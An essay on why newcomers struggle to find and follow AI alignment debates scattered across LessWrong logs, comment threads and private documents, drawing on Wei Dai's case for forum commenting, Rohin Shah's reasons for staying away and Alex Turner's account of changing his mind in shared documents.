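Most of this estimate still rests on Moorhouse's guess, and Barnett's computer voices may not speak at 150 words a minute, so the total could easily be off by a couple of hours.

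Comments add to the reading time. Assuming they average 150 words each, the 199 comments in the series' closing discussion thread take about two hours to read, and the 713 under *AGI Ruin* take nearly seven and a half hours. The *AGI Ruin* list itself takes 36 minutes, so anyone who also wants to know what the critics said has about 12 times as much to read in the comments.

The blog posts in the 2008 debate fill roughly 430 book pages, and the table's entry for them is based on an assumed 300 words per page. Nobody seems to have tested how often people find these arguments by searching, so the last column is a judgement based on titles.

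| Exchange | Length | Places | Summary | Would a title lead a searcher to the argument? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008 | About 9 hours, without readers' comments | Blog, ebook and wiki index | Yes, in the ebook | Often, as with the chapter on Engelbart |
| Objections to amplification, 2017–2018 | Two main texts, an EA Forum thread, and about 45 minutes of comments under the FAQ | Three separate discussions | Of the proposal, but not of the objections | Rarely |
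| LeCun, Russell and others, 2019 | One thread | Facebook, two partial copies and a later Facebook thread | Bengio's, partway through | Yes for instrumental convergence, no for side arguments |
| MIRI conversations, 2021 | About 12 hours, plus 2 for the closing thread | Up to five copies of each log | Several, all partial | Only for broad subjects |
| Replies to *AGI Ruin*, 2022 | About 7½ hours of comments | Under the list, and in and under Christiano's post | Of some objections | Sometimes, by the number of the point |
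| Conjecture's discussions, 2022 | Two chats of about 2 hours each | One page each | Yes, on the same page | Only for broad subjects |
| Replies to the 2025 book | Not counted | LessWrong, Twitter and a private chat copied later | None known | Rarely |

Conjecture's discussions take newcomers the least time to catch up on. The 2,000-word summary takes about eight minutes to read, but someone who reads only that will come away with the mistaken claim about failed takeovers.

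*Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists as many as five copies of a single MIRI log, which makes a newcomer more likely to come across one. But when a reader asked on the EA Forum what "consequentialist" meant, the useful answer they got didn't appear under the LessWrong copy.

### What people failed to find

One reader used a phone to read long LessWrong posts aloud while doing other things. After somebody said this sounded convenient, the reader recorded the first MIRI log, shared it in *TTS audio of Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*, and planned to record the rest. Steven Byrnes then pointed out that the Nonlinear Library already had a recording. If someone keen enough to make a recording missed the existing one, a casual visitor probably would too.

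Useful overviews also end up in comments. Deep in the closing thread, Bensinger listed the important questions on which people in the field seemed to disagree. He grouped them under headings such as how hard alignment is, what the first AGI systems should do, how secret the research should be, and whether AGI needs new ideas or only larger versions of current systems. A newcomer might want this list before reading the logs, but it comes after all of them. One blogger, who doubted that human-level AI would ever arrive and had read only "bits and pieces" of the series, copied the list to his own blog so he could find it again.

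Readers who find the right page may still miss the relevant sentence. Under *AGI Ruin*, a commenter called evhub dismisses one of the points as an answer to a particular bad plan, then adds a criticism of his own. LessWrong's shortened view cuts the comment off in the middle of the word "own", so readers don't see the criticism unless they click.

These stories show how people miss things, but not how often. Nobody appears to have run a fair test, which would give newcomers a list of objections and time their searches for the best replies.

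### What the speakers took for granted

*Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* is probably the worst place to start reading. It opens at section 9.14, because the first part of the conversation is in another post. Shulman's first message adds to "the earlier discussion" about animals, then moves on to elephant brains, the genetics of intelligence, the American economy and his bet on AlphaGo. Later Yudkowsky asks what would tell Shulman that he was in "the Eliezerverse", a world that behaves as Yudkowsky expects. The speakers have trouble too. When Yudkowsky presses him on this, Shulman replies, "You may be confusing my views and Paul's."

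The second Ngo and Yudkowsky log is not much easier. Ngo says Christiano's arguments about the period before "RSI" are strong, and asks how far they changed Yudkowsky's mind. A newcomer has to know that RSI is recursive self-improvement and what Christiano argued, but the log of Christiano arguing it live comes later in the series.

The effort required of newcomers may affect the quality of the criticism as well as the number of readers. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* reports Hanson's observation that small groups with surprising beliefs develop their own language, which sceptical outsiders seldom bother to learn. The outsiders then object that the belief is implausible in general, and the insiders complain that nobody has answered their arguments. The post does answer Yudkowsky's arguments in detail, but its writer was already an alignment researcher, who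 put the chance of doom at about 5 per cent. This fits Hanson's explanation, but it is a single case, and outsiders may also not engage because they think the general objection is good enough.

Some readers do ask for help. Under the first log, one wrote that he still didn't understand the argument against simply asking an AI for a workable plan, and wondered whether he was being thick. Several people explained it in different ways. The reader then asked why good intentions should be harder to learn than ability, if developers reward both while they can still understand the AI's answers. Somebody replied that ability helps an AI earn almost any complicated, long-term reward, so even a flawed reward teaches it. The reply added that good intentions help with very few rewards, and a slightly wrong reward can teach the wrong aim. The reader thought about how power corrupts people, and said he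 was moving towards this view.

Shah pressed Yudkowsky on nearly the same question in the last log of the series. A reader who finds Yudkowsky's replies there about lasers and evolution unconvincing may not know that the comments under the first log contain a clearer answer.

### Whether a later reply changed the argument

A newcomer who understands an argument may have read only an old version of it. For example, Ngo claimed in the first log that genes pass on very little knowledge. A commenter named John objected that most of the genome is junk, so evolution had plenty of room to store more if that would have helped. Someone else answered that useful genes, unlike junk, need upkeep because mutations damage them in every generation. John replied that needing upkeep for each useful gene doesn't limit how many there can be.

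Ngo then separated three possible obstacles to passing on knowledge through genes: it is hard to get knowledge from parents' brains into genes, it is hard to get it out again into children's brains, and large genomes are a biological burden. He agreed that the third was probably not the main obstacle. He also said he would be wrong if passing on more knowledge this way wouldn't be very useful. This is a better claim than the one in the log, but Ngo made it in a comment.

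The best reply to an argument may also be in another log, where someone who reads only the original debate will miss it. In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky said that regulation would stop AI from greatly raising economic growth. In another log, Shulman went through the American economy sector by sector and found large parts that the law would hardly hold back, including factories, warehouses, sales and nearly all of software development. Even in medicine and law, he argued, a licensed person could pass on a machine's advice. Yudkowsky answered that the same reasoning would have wrongly predicted that some country would rush out Covid vaccines well before American regulators approved them. Shulman replied that medicines are among the most heavily regulated tenth of the economy, so they are a poor guide to the rest.

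Sometimes a correction is published before the mistake it corrects. Shah's revised summary was in the Alignment Newsletter (2022) by 23 January, when Rob Miles's audio edition appeared, but the log containing Shah's draft came out on 28 February. The log's introduction mentions the revision, though most threads don't include such a note.

It is unknown how often a later reply overturns an argument. Missing such a reply may still be the most serious of these problems for newcomers because, unlike someone who knows they haven't found an exchange, a reader who has found an abandoned claim has no reason to keep looking.

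### The case for commenting

Wei Dai argued in *Forum participation as a research strategy* (2019) that commenting on forums is a good way to do research and that others should try it. He had noticed that his best ideas came from mailing lists and forums, but he was embarrassed to tell people he mostly commented on other people's posts.

His main reason was that it felt more like play than work. Planning to comment on a post also showed him what background he lacked, and the fear of asking a stupid question made him learn it. Taking part kept him up to date as well. For example, he had ignored one colleague's research until a contest made him want to join in. Following many threads at once let him combine other people's half-finished ideas, which he said was how his "updateless" theory of rational choice came about. Arguing with people also taught him what they already believed, which helped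 him explain new ideas.

All these benefits go to the person who comments, as Dai said himself, and he recommended thinking of commenting as something to do for oneself. He also admitted that posts took him more effort, so he sometimes wrote comments when he should perhaps have written posts, though he warned that he might be unusual in finding comments so easy. The debates probably stay in threads in large part because the writer has already got most of the benefit by the time the thread ends, and turning it into an essay would be extra work for other people's sake.

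One commenter broadly agreed, because he thought alignment research lacked ideas more than papers. But he said that in many fields ideas are common, and the useful contribution is showing that one of them works, which takes long stretches of working alone. He added that forum discussions are often long and winding, and that even when they end in agreement, the transcript isn't much use to later readers. Dai accepted that his advice wouldn't suit everyone.

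Speed is another advantage. Dai had argued earlier that online discussion is better than pre-publication peer review, and the thread about genes is a good example. Strangers tested a claim, found the weak part and got a clearer version from Ngo. A journal reviewer might have caught the same weakness, but would have done so in private and much more slowly.

Readers can also learn from watching an unedited disagreement. Dai wanted researchers to post their private chats so that others could follow along, ask questions, spot errors both sides were making and pick up discussion skills. Readers can also check a summary against its transcript, which Conjecture's mistake showed to be useful. If Christiano and Alfour had written an essay together instead, they might have left out the question about failed takeovers.

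### Who would pay for tidying up

Olah and Carter thought that distillation offers researchers little reward. What happened to Moorhouse's proposal supports them, although recording a text is a much simpler job than rewriting it. At least five people offered to help with the reading. Michael Aird promised money from his own pocket: up to $500 for a microphone, and $20 an hour for as much as five hours of work on each hour of audio, with a limit of $1,500 in all. Fourteen hours of audio would have come to

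14 × 5 × $20 = $1,400

before the microphone, so his offer nearly covered the job, and he thought a charitable fund might pay more. Other people offered about $230 to anyone who would give each speaker a different voice in the Nonlinear Library's version. Someone from the Library estimated that this would take one to four tedious hours, but had no time to manage it.

Aird also said he would rather Moorhouse didn't do the project himself if it cut into his working hours, because Moorhouse's time was too valuable. Aird was probably right, and the same is true of most people who understand these debates well enough to explain them. Barnett commented under the proposal the day after it appeared, and came back nearly four years later, in October 2025, to announce his own podcast.

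Commenting doesn't pay either. Dai knew of no organisation that explicitly supported researchers who spent most of their time commenting, and he suggested that some should. But commenters get quick replies and some recognition, whereas someone who summarises a thread may get a list of corrections.

### Why some researchers stay away

Shortly before he recommended commenting, Dai asked what discouraged people from taking part in LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Shah answered that most people there shared assumptions about AI safety that he didn't hold, and that writing comments took far more effort than talking.

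Shah first called these assumptions "the MIRI viewpoint", then withdrew the name because it wasn't quite right. He associated them with a strong focus on extremely superintelligent systems and on utility functions, which give every outcome a score. People with this outlook also preferred exact answers to methods that could survive errors, and expected each idea to connect by logical steps to a complete solution. Shah thought some of this was reasonable in moderation. Dai asked whether the problem was the votes, the posts or the replies, and Shah said all three. He had written a series of posts whose first two chapters were meant to prepare readers who thought differently for the third, which gave his own view. The third chapter got fewer votes than most of the rest.

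He was most discouraged that so few people on the forums thought as he did. He talked to like-minded people at the Berkeley research centre where he worked. He also felt obliged to answer critical comments even when he didn't expect to find them useful. Dai told him not to feel obliged, and Shah agreed but said this was hard to do.

So a newcomer can't treat the threads as a fair sample of what researchers think. If people who reject the common assumptions tend to stay away, some of the best objections will be missing, and an unanswered argument may look stronger than it is. Dai had a similar worry when critics of Christiano's proposal kept their objections to themselves.

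The effort of debating in threads was a separate problem. Shah and Turner had once moved from a comment thread to private messages, and Shah estimated that they came to understand each other about five times as fast. When asked why, he said he thought the quick replies mattered most. Privacy and the small text box helped somewhat, because he could say things without justifying them and explain only the ones Turner disputed. But he doubted that he would understand the chat himself if he reread it two months later, and it would have been useless to other readers if he hadn't written and posted a distillation.

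### Private documents

Turner once complained that comment threads seldom change important beliefs, and that people mostly use them to explain why they aren't idiots. A researcher who had been arguing with him about deceptive AI replied that this was to be expected, since both men had spent years on the subject and a few short comments were unlikely to change either one's mind. The researcher thought the only good way to discuss such things was in person and in private, though he considered LessWrong one of the least bad alternatives and much better than Twitter.

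About a year later Turner wrote that he no longer believed this explanation, because he had changed his own mind quickly several times. In early 2022 he took two weeks to give up a view of alignment that he had built over four years. The arguments came from another researcher, Quintin Pope, and most of the evidence that persuaded Turner was in comment threads on shared Google documents. Later that year, after thousands of hours of work on related questions, he realised in about ten minutes that he had no good evidence for the common claim that training makes agents maximise reward. In 2023 an experiment seemed to contradict his new theory. He considered on a walk that the theory might be completely wrong, then found that he had plotted the data incorrectly.

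Turner concluded that people in public comments work hard to avoid looking wrong and forget that they are supposed to be finding out what is true. He partly blamed LessWrong for drawing attention to who agrees with whom. His first example is evidence against the idea that writing is too slow a medium, since that exchange took place in written comments on a document. The obvious difference from public comments is that hardly anyone is watching. But the example is Turner's memory of a single exchange, and Pope may have had unusually good arguments.

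If Turner's experience is common, newcomers are least likely to read some of the most persuasive exchanges in the field. Shared documents have no public comment count, and search engines don't cover them unless somebody makes them public. Parts of public debates also move into such documents. One reader of the first MIRI log wrote his objections in a Google document, then pasted a few excerpts under the log.
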